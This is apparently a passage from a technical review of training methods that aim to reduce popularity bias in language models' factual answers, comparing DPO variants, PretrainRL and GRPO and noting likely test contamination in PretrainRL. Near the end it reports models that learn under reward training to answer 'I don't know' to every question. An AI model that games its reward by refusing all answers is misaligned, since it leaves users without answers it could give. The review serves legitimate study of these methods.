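$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

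Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred and rejected responses. In training runs on 512-pair subsets of a chatbot dataset, a higher score consistently came with a larger drop, or a smaller rise, in the preferred responses' log-probability.

The score is less useful for short factual answers. Any two single-token answers to the same question have a CHES of zero because the model predicts both from the same hidden state, so the score can't distinguish Rome from Vienna as a negative. It tends to flag wrong answers with more tokens than the correct one, because the inner products between hidden states are usually positive.

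Razin and colleagues also found that DPO can still have the opposite of its intended effect when both responses in a pair are sampled from the model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was penalising acceptable answers. The closest equivalent in factual training is a correct answer marked wrong, such as penalising "Firenze" to promote "Florence".

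Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates. Adding a next-token loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Human-labelled pairs of responses from a range of other models caused no displacement, even though they were off-policy. In this experiment, the difference between the two responses mattered more than whether the model had written them.

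*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives another example with two correct answers, this time to an arithmetic question. DPO lowered the preferred answer's log-probability from −14.3 to −121.5. MaPPO multiplies the rejected answer's term by the difference between the two answers' quality scores. Here the scores were 0.95 and 0.91, so only 4% of the penalty remained, and the preferred answer's log-probability rose to −10.4 instead. For factual questions, the method would need a scorer that recognises "Firenze" as correct.

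### Reducing the penalty on improbable answers

Gradient-Gated DPO reduces the penalty when the rejected response is already improbable. It multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a gate:

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big)$$

In the main version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, $\tau = 0.10$ is the threshold and $\alpha = 50$ makes the transition steep. For a single-token answer, $s$ is its probability. The gate is almost 1 for Rome (probability 0.60), 0.5 for Naples (0.10) and about 0.05 for Turin (0.04), so it works like a gradual probability cut-off. Training recalculates the gate at every step, so the penalty on Rome would fade as Rome became improbable.

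The gate also usefully breaks the cancellation in single-token pairs, so the logit of every answer outside the pair falls in proportion to $(1-g)p_j$. As $g$ approaches zero, the update becomes ordinary training on the correct answer. If the pair is Florence and Turin, Rome and Milan would then lose probability too.

Mouiche and Bahi tested the method on two datasets of chatbot responses. In Pythia-410M, trained on one of them, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90 and of unrelated responses by 27.55. With the gate, the log-probability of preferred responses rose by 1.17 and that of unrelated responses fell by 1.42. The gate raised the log-probability of preferred responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. It was not always needed, since ordinary DPO lowered that log-probability by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B on the first dataset.

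Other results make the explanation less certain. A version of the gate based on the response's least probable tokens never cut the penalty below 44% of its full strength, yet preferred responses rose by 1.30. Cal-DPO, an earlier method that pulls both responses towards fixed targets, raised preferred responses by 1.03 without a gate. Ren and Sutherland's preparatory fine-tuning left the drop at 12.20, although it reduced the damage to unrelated responses. To assess output quality, Mouiche and Bahi had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compare responses to just 30 prompts. The gated versions won 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, depending on the setting.

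### Protecting the alternatives

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, address squeezing in reinforcement learning, where a model generates solutions to problems and training rewards the correct ones and penalises the rest. They argue that collapse can occur even with these on-policy samples. Rewarding one correct solution lowers the probability of other correct solutions that the model didn't sample, and later penalties return very little probability to them. Once a solution becomes too rare to be sampled, it can no longer be rewarded.

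Their method adds a pull towards other plausible tokens whenever training penalises a wrong one. For a penalised token $y$, training lowers

$$\lambda_{\text{push}}\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} \;-\; \lambda_{\text{pull}}\frac{\sum_{k\in S}\pi_\theta(k)}{\sum_{k\in S}\pi_{\text{ref}}(k)}$$

In this expression

- $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the samples, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model;
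- $S$ contains the reference model's eight most probable tokens, except $y$ itself;
- the two $\lambda$ constants set the strength of the push and the pull.

Leaving $y$ out keeps the pull from undoing the penalty. Wang, Li and colleagues chose eight tokens after using Qwen2.5-Math-7B to predict the next token in worked solutions to 1,000 maths problems. The solution's actual next token was the model's top choice 83.84% of the time and among its top eight 97.47% of the time.

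On five maths benchmarks, the method improved first-attempt accuracy by up to 6% over baselines that penalise any departure from the reference model. It also recovered 1.5% to 3.3% in the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, which standard reinforcement learning tends to reduce.

Penalising a wrong answer is a poor fit for popularity bias on its own. The penalty raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. If Milan is 25 times as probable as Florence, a penalty on Rome would raise Milan's logit 25 times as much as Florence's. Florence remains available as an alternative, but the penalty doesn't favour the correct answer over another popular one.

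### Effects on other questions

For wrong answers that the model generates itself, the theory supports penalising the most probable one, pairing it with the correct answer, and reducing the penalty as the wrong answer becomes improbable. This prediction applies only to the questions in the training data.

In Ren and Sutherland's analysis, how a training step on one question affects the model's answers to another depends on how similarly its logits for the two questions respond to weight changes. When they trained a small network on handwritten digits, learning the label "4" from one image also raised the probability of "4" for images of similar-looking digits such as 9. In their language models, ordinary fine-tuning made the preferred response to one training question more probable as a response to other training questions, which they suggest could cause some factual errors.

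The same mechanism could therefore help or harm a model trained on facts. The penalty on Rome might carry over from Arno to other obscure departments, but also to Italy, where Rome is the correct answer. Repeated training towards Florence could make it a new popular answer. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that the penalty part of DPO influenced behaviour on unfamiliar inputs late in training, and suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than ordinary fine-tuning. But the language-model experiments behind the theory used chatbot responses, statements of agreement, refusals and maths solutions. They didn't measure how far a penalty on a popular city spreads from one place to another, or whether the correct city replaces it.

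## PretrainRL and the favourite wrong answers of each question type

PretrainRL is the most direct test of these ideas on facts. Liu and colleagues released it as a preprint in February 2026 and published it in July in the *Findings* of ACL, a large conference on language processing. The method pairs each correct answer with wrong answers that the model often gives to questions of the same type. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, from 13.05% to 37.69% on a benchmark with many obscure facts. Training on the correct answers alone produced more than two-thirds of that gain. Liu and colleagues probably tested the model on the same facts it had trained on.

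### The three sets of facts

The main benchmark is PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). Its roughly 14,000 questions are based on triples sampled at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. PopQA covers 16 relations and uses a fixed question template for each, such as "What is the capital of …?"

Liu and colleagues kept only the subjects with a single correct object, which left 12,518 questions in 15 relations. This avoids the most obvious false negatives, such as penalising a person's second occupation, but not those where a correct answer is missing from Wikidata. For example, a film listed only as a comedy may also be a drama. Genre is the third-largest relation in the set, with 1,530 questions.

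The second set has 16,390 Wikidata questions about capitals, industries, locations, materials, colours and shapes. The third, EntityQuestions, covers 24 relations, including birthplaces and record labels.

### One list per question type instead of one per fact

As described, the method chooses negatives for each fact separately. It runs beam search, then keeps either the wrong answers above a probability cut-off or a fixed number of them. Rome would become a negative for Arno because the model answers "Rome" when asked about Arno.

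As a shortcut in the experiments, Liu and colleagues recorded the model's answers to all the questions, found the 20 most frequent answers for each question type, and drew five negatives for each question at random from the pool for its type. The negatives for Arno were therefore five cities that the model often names as capitals, whether or not it would name them for Arno.

PretrainRL explains the shortcut as a way to improve efficiency, but the saving seems small. Reporting the untrained model's hit ratio already required a ranked list of 50 answers for every question, and those lists contained each question's own wrong answers.

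The pool suits the paper's diagnosis. If a model has learned P(object | relation), training should suppress the answers it gives most often across the whole relation, and a count over hundreds of questions identifies these more reliably than a single ranked list does. For an individual question, though, the model's most probable wrong answer has only about a one in four chance of being among the five drawn, even if it is in the pool. Some of the five may also be very improbable for that question, and training against them risks the squeezing effect.

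The pool will also miss most errors that come from the subject rather than the relation. A model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada probably doesn't give that answer for many other places, so Toronto won't be among the 20 capitals it names most often. A separate list of wrong answers for each fact would include Toronto.

Random drawing also penalises all 20 answers about equally often, regardless of their popularity. PopQA has 622 questions asking for a capital, so each city in the pool is a negative for about 155 of them in one pass. If Rome is in the pool, training penalises it about 155 times per pass and rewards it only for the few places whose capital it is.

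For questions about colours and shapes, the pool may contain nearly every plausible answer. Drawing negatives from it would then be close to picking wrong colours or shapes at random, so the negatives would no longer be especially popular answers.

### Two losses in the same step

PretrainRL minimises the sum of the DPO loss and the weighted next-token loss, so each training step lowers the wrong answer's probability relative to the correct answer's and also raises the correct answer's probability. The two happen together, although Liu and colleagues sum up their principle as "debiasing then learning". Despite the method's name, the model learns from answer pairs that are fixed in advance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it would generate new answers during training and receive rewards for them.

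In the earlier example, the DPO loss fell by about 0.18 while the probability of Florence halved. That halving adds log 2, or 0.69, to the next-token loss. If λ, the weight on the next-token loss, is above about 0.25, the combined loss rises, so minimizing it discourages this change.

The main experiments start from base models, which have been pretrained on general text but not yet trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues see popularity bias as a product of pretraining and want to correct it there. They also cite evidence that models struggle to learn new facts through fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning on unpopular facts may encourage them to make things up. But they apply the penalties after pretraining, in a short course of additional training on questions and answers. The method can also work on models already trained to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B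 went from 18.09% to 41.59% in one test.

Each training example gives a question with its correct answer, then the same question with a wrong answer. For PopQA, Liu and colleagues repeated the dataset three times, giving about 38,000 samples, and trained on these for one pass. They tried four values of β from 0.05 to 1.0 and chose 0.1. In testing, they put two solved examples before each question and asked for an answer in as few words as possible.

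### The baseline with the same kind of loss

The combined loss already existed. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had used almost the same one to teach a model to solve maths problems:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $y_w$ is a worked solution that reaches the correct answer, $|y_w|$ is its length in tokens, and $\alpha$ plays the role of λ. They tried four values of $\alpha$ and chose 1.

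The larger difference is that PretrainRL draws all its negatives from a pool collected before training, whereas Pang and colleagues generated new pairs each round. They had the model write 30 solutions to each problem, then trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The updated model wrote the solutions for the next round and also became the new reference model for DPO.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with a separate test set, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four. Three comparisons bear on PretrainRL:

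- Using the first round's pairs, DPO without the next-token term reached only 61.8%. The correct solutions became less probable during that training, whereas with the extra term they became more probable.
- Training only on the correct solutions reached 65.2%. It also made the incorrect solutions more probable, almost as probable as the correct ones.
- Twice as many pairs in a single round gave 74.8%, but a second round with fresh pairs gave 78.0%.

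The last result suggests that PretrainRL might do better if it rebuilt its pool as the model changed. But maths solutions are only a loose analogy, because they are long and share a lot of text, so training on a correct solution can easily make an incorrect one more probable too. Florence and Rome are alternatives for the same few tokens, so training on Florence already lowers the probability of Rome somewhat.

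Liu and colleagues report that PretrainRL beat this method, known as iterative RPO. Because the two losses are so similar, PretrainRL's advantage presumably comes from its choice of negatives or from how they ran the iterative RPO baseline.

### How much the penalties added

Liu and colleagues also trained models with each loss on its own, using the same amount of data. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the hit ratio for a list of 50 answers, both as percentages.

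| Model and facts | Before | DPO alone | Next-token loss alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 13.05 (31.60) | 9.67 (18.06) | 29.97 (60.36) | 37.69 (66.39) |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16.32 (37.06) | 13.08 (22.17) | 38.53 (69.17) | 48.61 (74.92) |
| Qwen3-4B, Wikidata set | 20.65 (66.96) | 33.84 (47.46) | 37.42 (79.32) | 46.20 (78.98) |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikidata set | 23.96 (70.43) | 38.51 (49.49) | 31.45 (78.78) | 47.58 (77.10) |

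The difference between the last two columns is the fairest measure of what the negatives contribute, and it ranges from 7.7 to 16.1 percentage points. The next-token loss produced most of the improvement in three of the four rows. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B on the Wikidata set, the penalties produced about two-thirds of it.

Dividing accuracy by the hit ratio gives roughly the share of listed correct answers that the model ranks first. On the Wikidata set, adding the penalties slightly lowered the hit ratio but raised this share from 47% to 58% for the 4B model and from 40% to 62% for the 8B model. The penalties seem to have moved correct answers to the top of lists that already contained them, as intended. I find no stronger evidence for the idea in the paper's figures.

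 On PopQA the share rose too, from 50% to 57% and from 56% to 65%, and the hit ratio rose by about six points.

DPO alone, by contrast, pushed many correct answers off the list. On PopQA it lowered accuracy below that of the untrained model and cut the 4B model's hit ratio from 31.60% to 18.06%. On the Wikidata set it raised accuracy, but the hit ratio still fell.

Meanwhile, the reported probability of the correct answer on PopQA rose from 12.38% to 33.88%, averaged over only the questions whose correct answer was still on the list. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a substantial increase in the probability of the preferred answers. If missing answers are counted as zero, the average rises from about 3.9% to 6.1%. The model became more confident about the facts it kept and lost others. Training with both losses gives an average of about 20.9% by the same calculation.

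The probability figures may have a deeper problem. After next-token training on the Wikidata set, the 4B model answered 37.42% of questions correctly, yet the average probability of listed correct answers was only 2.57%. If both figures are right, the correct answers that the model ranked first had an average probability of at most about 5.5%, which is surprisingly low for the top answer to a question about a colour or a shape.

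In an even stranger example from the paper, the model was asked what Yungay is the capital of. It ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th out of 50, with a probability of about $5.6 \times 10^{-33}$. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model retains a latent memory of the fact. But no realistic amount of sampling would produce an answer that improbable, and a model could produce "Yungay Province" just by adding a common word to the name in the question. The probabilities may be so small because the scores include text after the answer. Accuracy and the hit ratio are more reliable measures than these probabilities.

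### Signs that the test facts were also the training facts

Liu and colleagues don't describe a held-out test set. Three copies of the 12,518 PopQA questions make 37,554, which is close to the roughly 38,000 training samples they report. They therefore seem to have trained on the whole dataset, including every test question.

The results for different model sizes support the same conclusion. The last column of this table is the accuracy after training minus the hit ratio before training.

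| Model, on PopQA | Accuracy before | Hit ratio before | Accuracy after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.05% | 31.60% | 37.69% | 6.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.32% | 37.06% | 48.61% | 11.6 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.41% | 41.57% | 63.44% | 21.9 points |

The difference means that for at least 21.9% of the questions, the 14B model gave a correct answer after training that had not been among its 50 most probable answers before. Liu and colleagues consider a model to know a fact if the answer is on that list. By that standard, the 14B model learned many new facts, presumably from the training set. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger gains of larger models partly to latent knowledge that the training makes accessible, but larger models may simply memorise more from the same three repetitions.

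If so, the experiments show that penalising popular answers helps a model memorise facts it is being taught, which is useful, but they don't show that the bias shrinks on other facts. The comparison between training with and without negatives is still fair, since both models saw the same facts. The comparison with commercial models would then be uneven. Liu and colleagues point out that large closed models do poorly on PopQA, but those models had not just been trained on its answers.

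The gains may not carry over. Yang and colleagues removed test questions about trained facts and found that DPO with their own pairs raised PopQA accuracy by less than one point in each of three models.

A held-out test on PopQA would need a careful split. The dataset asks both for the capital of a place and for what a city is the capital of, so a random split could put one version of a fact in training and the other in the test. EntityQuestions would have been easier because, according to *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (2024), it comes already split into 176,560 training, 22,068 development and 22,075 test questions.

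The text of the preprint by Liu and colleagues gives the size of that dataset as 1.75 million questions in one place and 17,000 in another, but the counts in its table of relations add up to 174,797. The table's total is almost certainly right, because it is close to the size of the public training split and the other two figures each differ from it by a factor of about ten. Five pairs per question would then make about 874,000 pairs, not the 8.7 million that the preprint reports.

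The gains on EntityQuestions were smaller. Accuracy rose from 16.39% to 28.22% for the 4B model and from 21.45% to 31.39% for the 8B model, so the larger model gained less, unlike on PopQA. EntityQuestions has about 14 times as many facts as PopQA, and Liu and colleagues repeated it only twice and used a lower learning rate. Weaker memorisation would explain the smaller gains.

### No separate results for popular and rare facts

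None of the paper's four measures counts how often a model still gives a popular but wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also don't report separate results for popular and rare facts, although PopQA has the necessary data. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that each PopQA question comes with popularity figures for its subject and object, based on Wikipedia page views. One could use these figures to compare obscure subjects whose correct object is famous with those whose correct object is not. Over-correction would lower accuracy in the first group.

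Overall accuracy can hide such differences. *When Not to Trust Language Models* tested models of increasing size on PopQA and found that most of the improvement came from questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo 6B scored 15% and the much larger GPT-3 only 19%. Accuracy also depends on the relation. For relations with few possible answers, models often gave the dominant one, such as red for colours. A model can score well on those questions without knowing the facts, and the penalties could lead it to miss some that it had guessed correctly.

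### Does it matter that the model supplied the wrong answers?

Liu and colleagues tested their choice of negatives against random draws from the most popular 10% of PopQA's objects, keeping everything else the same. The 4B model reached 24.75% accuracy with the popular objects as negatives and 37.69% with negatives from its own answers. The 8B model reached 35.47% and 48.61%, respectively.

By these numbers, popularity-based negatives would be worse than none, since next-token training without negatives had reached 29.97% and 38.53% on PopQA. The paper doesn't discuss this.

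That could happen if many of them were poor rivals to the correct answer. The preprint's description includes no mention of grouping the popular objects by relation. If they weren't grouped, a question about a capital might have been paired with a film genre or a famous director, which the model would hardly ever give as an answer. The self-generated pool always matched the question type, so the advantage of self-generated negatives could come entirely from that match. A better comparison would use the 20 most viewed cities on Wikipedia as one pool and the 20 cities the model names most often as the other.

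The table behind this comparison also contains an error. Its caption refers to PopQA, and the PretrainRL rows match the PopQA results elsewhere in the preprint. But the rows for the untrained models are identical to those for EntityQuestions on all four measures, including accuracies of 16.39% and 21.45%. The simplest explanation is that someone copied the wrong baseline rows. If the popularity-based results also came from EntityQuestions, they should be compared with PretrainRL's 28.22% and 31.39% on that dataset, and popularity-based sampling would be better for the 8B model. The abstract of the July version makes the same general claims as the preprint's abstract and mentions no correction.

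The paper does not test how many negatives to use or how probable they should be, although the fixed count and the probability cut-off are central to the method as described. Every run draws five negatives from a pool of 20.

### Effects on other abilities

Liu and colleagues also ran five general benchmarks on Qwen3-4B before and after PretrainRL, and on a version trained with supervised fine-tuning. The first column of scores comes from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which gives results for the same base model.

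| Benchmark | Published score | Before training | After PretrainRL | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | – | 50.81 | 49.06 | 29.38 |
| MMLU (multiple choice in many subjects) | 72.99 | 52.39 | 52.01 | 31.76 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 54.10 | 14.46 | 17.22 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 87.79 | 83.62 | 80.97 | 0.53 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 72.59 | 71.80 | 66.07 | 4.02 |

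The PretrainRL paper concludes that the method causes no noticeable decline in overall performance, and the average falls by only about 1.6 points. But BBH drops by 5.7 points, from 71.80 to 66.07, which is a substantial loss from a short course of training on factual questions.

The scores published in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* make the loss harder to dismiss. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the untrained model scored close to the published figures on GSM8K and BBH, the two benchmarks with the largest declines. On MMLU and MATH, it scored about 21 and 40 points lower than the published figures. Different prompts or ways of reading the model's answers could account for gaps of that size, but a test that underestimates a model's ability by so much may also fail to detect damage to it.

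Fine-tuning did far more damage, with the GSM8K score falling almost to zero. The model had probably stopped writing out its reasoning after training on answers a few words long. But PretrainRL also trains on short correct answers, so it isn't clear why it didn't cause the same collapse. Benchmark scores for next-token training alone would help show whether the DPO term prevented the collapse or the fine-tuning run differed in some other way.

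All five benchmarks also test material far from the facts used in training. Reasoning tasks and exam questions can reveal broad damage to the model, but they are unlikely to show whether it still gives popular answers when those are correct.

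## The most frequent wrong answer of sixteen, tested on held-out facts

Yang and colleagues used DPO to train models to prefer the correct answer over their own most frequent wrong answer among 16 samples. On held-out facts, this raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, averaged over three models and three benchmarks. Reinforcement learning, which also penalises the model's own wrong answers but keeps sampling new ones, raised it by about ten points.

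That difference doesn't measure the value of fresh negatives. The two methods differ in several other ways, and on the one benchmark with published training curves, DPO didn't improve accuracy even on the questions the models trained on.

### Keeping trained facts out of the test

The three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their developers had already trained them to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues prompted them to answer with a single entity and no reasoning. Besides PopQA, the researchers used TriviaQA (trivia questions), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and SimpleQA (deliberately difficult questions). They trained on 10,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, 5,000 from PopQA and 2,000 from SimpleQA.

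They removed test questions that overlapped with training questions in two stages. First, they used an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity, to find the ten training questions most similar to each test question. For each pair with a similarity above 0.8, they then used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to check whether both questions were about the same relation of the same subject, and dropped the test question if they were. This removed 322 of PopQA's 9,011 test questions and 511 of TriviaQA's 11,313.

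Two questions that share only an answer don't count as overlapping. This is reasonable, since training a model on the capital of Tuscany doesn't teach it where the Uffizi is. But the rule also treats PopQA's reversed facts as new because their subjects differ, so some PopQA test questions may be easier than they should be for all the methods.

### DPO and the alternatives

The table gives accuracy on the held-out questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains on the correct answers alone. Rejection fine-tuning samples five answers per question from the current model, trains on one of the correct ones, and repeats this for up to 15 rounds. Neither method penalises any answer.

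| Model and benchmark | Before | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning | Rejection fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 63.54 | 64.40 | 62.35 | 65.21 | 69.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 30.15 | 30.48 | 29.45 | 36.70 | 46.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 23.52 | 24.49 | 29.52 | 27.75 | 31.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SimpleQA | 5.43 | 5.11 | 5.43 | 5.52 | 4.74 |
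| OLMo-2-7B, TriviaQA | 54.86 | 55.62 | 57.67 | 59.63 | 65.85 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Natural Questions | 22.79 | 23.06 | 25.39 | 25.33 | 36.91 |
| OLMo-2-7B, PopQA | 21.07 | 21.28 | 25.74 | 25.93 | 27.48 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SimpleQA | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 3.65 | 4.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 49.39 | 52.43 | 51.79 | 53.65 | 59.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 21.42 | 22.94 | 23.67 | 27.03 | 34.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 16.96 | 17.82 | 22.07 | 21.16 | 22.27 |
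| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA | 4.15 | 4.15 | 3.97 | 4.01 | 3.88 |

On Natural Questions, DPO raised Llama's accuracy by 0.33 percentage points, or about 11 of the 3,300 test questions. Reinforcement learning raised it by 16.24 points, or about 536 questions. On SimpleQA, no method changed any model's accuracy by as much as one point.

Reinforcement learning has a much smaller advantage on PopQA, the benchmark closest to the problem of popular answers. Supervised fine-tuning raised Llama's score from 23.52% to 29.52%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 31.44%. For Qwen, the two methods scored almost the same. This may be because PopQA uses the same few question templates in training and testing. Fine-tuning could teach the model what sort of answer each template expects, such as how specific an occupation should be, without improving its recall.

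A majority vote over 32 samples from the untrained model gave only marginal gains, as one would expect if the model's most probable answer is wrong. If Rome is the most probable answer for Arno, drawing more samples only makes Rome more likely to win the vote.

Reinforcement learning also improves larger models. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 34.64% to 49.61%. Training on one benchmark also improved accuracy on the others, except where SimpleQA was involved.

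### What the weak DPO result leaves open

On Natural Questions, DPO left accuracy flat for all three models on both the training and test questions. If a model hasn't learned the training facts, the experiment can't show whether learning them would have helped with other facts.

The training may have been too weak. Yang and colleagues give the learning rate and the number of passes for reinforcement learning, but not for DPO.

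DPO may instead have replaced one wrong answer with another. In the earlier softmax example, training the model to prefer Florence to Rome left Milan as the most probable answer. Accuracy would not change, even though the training had suppressed Rome. The paper doesn't report how often the model still gave the rejected answer, which would distinguish the two explanations.

A third possibility is that DPO needed to be combined with the next-token loss, as it did on PopQA in *PretrainRL*. Yang and colleagues mention no such term. *PretrainRL* also started from base models and drew five negatives for each question, whereas Yang and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and a single fixed negative. The two results are therefore compatible, but neither study tested the combined loss on facts known to be held out.

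The table shows that one DPO recipe did little. It doesn't show that self-generated negatives are useless, or that this recipe failed because its negatives were fixed. One could test whether fixed negatives were the cause by comparing two DPO runs with the same loss and number of updates, replacing the negatives after each pass in only one of them.

### How GRPO uses wrong answers

The reinforcement learning method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the current model samples a group of answers, five in this case. A grader gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

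$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}$$

$A_i$ is called the advantage of answer $i$. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If one answer in five is correct, it gets an advantage of 2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. If four are correct, each gets 0.5 and the wrong answer gets −2. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

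GRPO therefore penalises Rome only when a correct answer turns up in the same group. If Florence has a probability of 0.01, that happens in about 5% of groups. DPO doesn't have this limitation, because the answer key supplies Florence even if the model never produces it.

But Yang and colleagues made eight passes through the data with GRPO, so the model produced 40 answers to each training question. An answer whose probability stayed at 0.01 would have a 33% chance of appearing at least once. When it appears, its large advantage makes it more likely to appear again.

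The negatives also change as the model's errors change, unlike those in a fixed DPO pair. Once Milan replaces Rome as the most common wrong answer, most of the penalties apply to Milan.

Yang and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to the combination of fresh samples and penalties. Rejection fine-tuning uses fresh samples without penalties, and GRPO beat it by 1.1 to 11.6 points outside SimpleQA, though by only 1.1 to 3.7 points on PopQA. This comparison is the study's closest measure of what penalizing fresh wrong answers adds, but the two methods differ in other ways too. Rejection fine-tuning gives a rare correct answer no extra weight and updates its samples less often. It was also unstable, and Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions collapsed after an early peak.

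### Which facts the models recovered

To see which errors GRPO corrected, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers per test question from each untrained model. They then examined the questions the model had got wrong under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Training was more likely to correct an error when the correct answer had appeared more often among the samples.

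| Correct answers among 128 samples | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

A model that is right in most of its samples, as in the last row, can still need correcting because its correct answers can be split between several wordings. If "Florence" and "Firenze" each have a probability of 0.3 and "Rome" has 0.4, greedy decoding gives "Rome" although 60% of samples are correct.

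The model may know a fact even when its count of correct answers is zero, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 has about a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 draws.

The pass@k curves, which show the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, support the same conclusion. After training, the models did about as well with one or two samples as they had with 16 or 32 before. By 256 samples, the gap between the trained and untrained models had narrowed substantially. Training seems mainly to have moved correct answers up the ranking, as a remedy for popularity bias needs to do. But Yang and colleagues don't report whether the errors that disappeared were popular answers. The repair rates also leave out questions that the models originally got right, so they don't show how many of those answers became wrong after training.

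The hardest questions were the most useful for training. Yang and colleagues sorted the questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions by the same count of correct samples and trained separate models on equally large subsets. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone recovered 83% of the full gain on average. Questions with 3 to 64 correct samples recovered 70%, and those with 65 or more recovered 31%. Combining the first two groups recovered the full gain.

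The average reward on the hardest questions started near zero and rose steadily, so the models eventually found some of the answers. But the gain was on held-out facts, which means training must have changed something more general than the recall of particular answers. It could have improved the models' access to knowledge, or their ability to phrase answers in a way the grader accepts.

### The effect of a stricter grader

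In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-72B graded the answers and accepted any wording with the right meaning. When Yang and colleagues trained models on Natural Questions with exact string matching instead, which rewards an answer only if it matches the answer key, most of the gain disappeared.

| Model | Before | Trained with exact matching | Trained with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.15% | 32.12% | 46.39% |
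| OLMo-2-7B | 22.79% | 24.15% | 36.91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.42% | 25.12% | 34.12% |

Their explanation is that exact matching makes rewards too sparse. If the answer key has "Florence" and all five samples are "Firenze", the model gets no reward and learns nothing from the group.

Exact matching can also penalise correct answers. Suppose the five samples are "Florence", "Firenze", "Florence, Italy", "Rome" and "Rome". The judge accepts the first three, so each of those gets an advantage of about 0.8 and each "Rome" gets about −1.2. Exact matching accepts only "Florence", which gets an advantage of 2. The other four each get −0.5, so training penalises "Firenze" as much as "Rome".

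The experiment can't separate the effect of sparse rewards from the effect of penalising correct answers that use the wrong wording. A version that neither rewarded nor penalised those answers would keep the rewards just as sparse, so if accuracy recovered, those penalties caused the drop.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides separate evidence that such penalties can destroy knowledge. Yue and Vance used GRPO to train models to answer a question or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of a correct answer. On Natural Questions, string matching rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. In four of six Qwen2.5-7B runs, the model ended up saying "I don't know" to everything. When Yue and Vance blocked that reply, these models got about 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

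Missing rewards alone would have left the model roughly unchanged. But the option to abstain probably made the collapse worse, because "I don't know" earned a higher reward than every rejected answer in its group. Yang and colleagues offered no such option, and their models still improved slightly with exact matching.

String matching can work if it is less strict. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) gave an answer half the full reward if it contained the correct string along with other words. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before answering, on TriviaQA, and its exact-match score there rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. A looser score, the share of responses whose extracted answer contained the correct one, rose only from 60.1% to 70.0%, so much of the exact-match gain was in wording. But the looser score also rose on Natural Questions,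 from 30.7% to 34.9%, so not all of the improvement was specific to TriviaQA.

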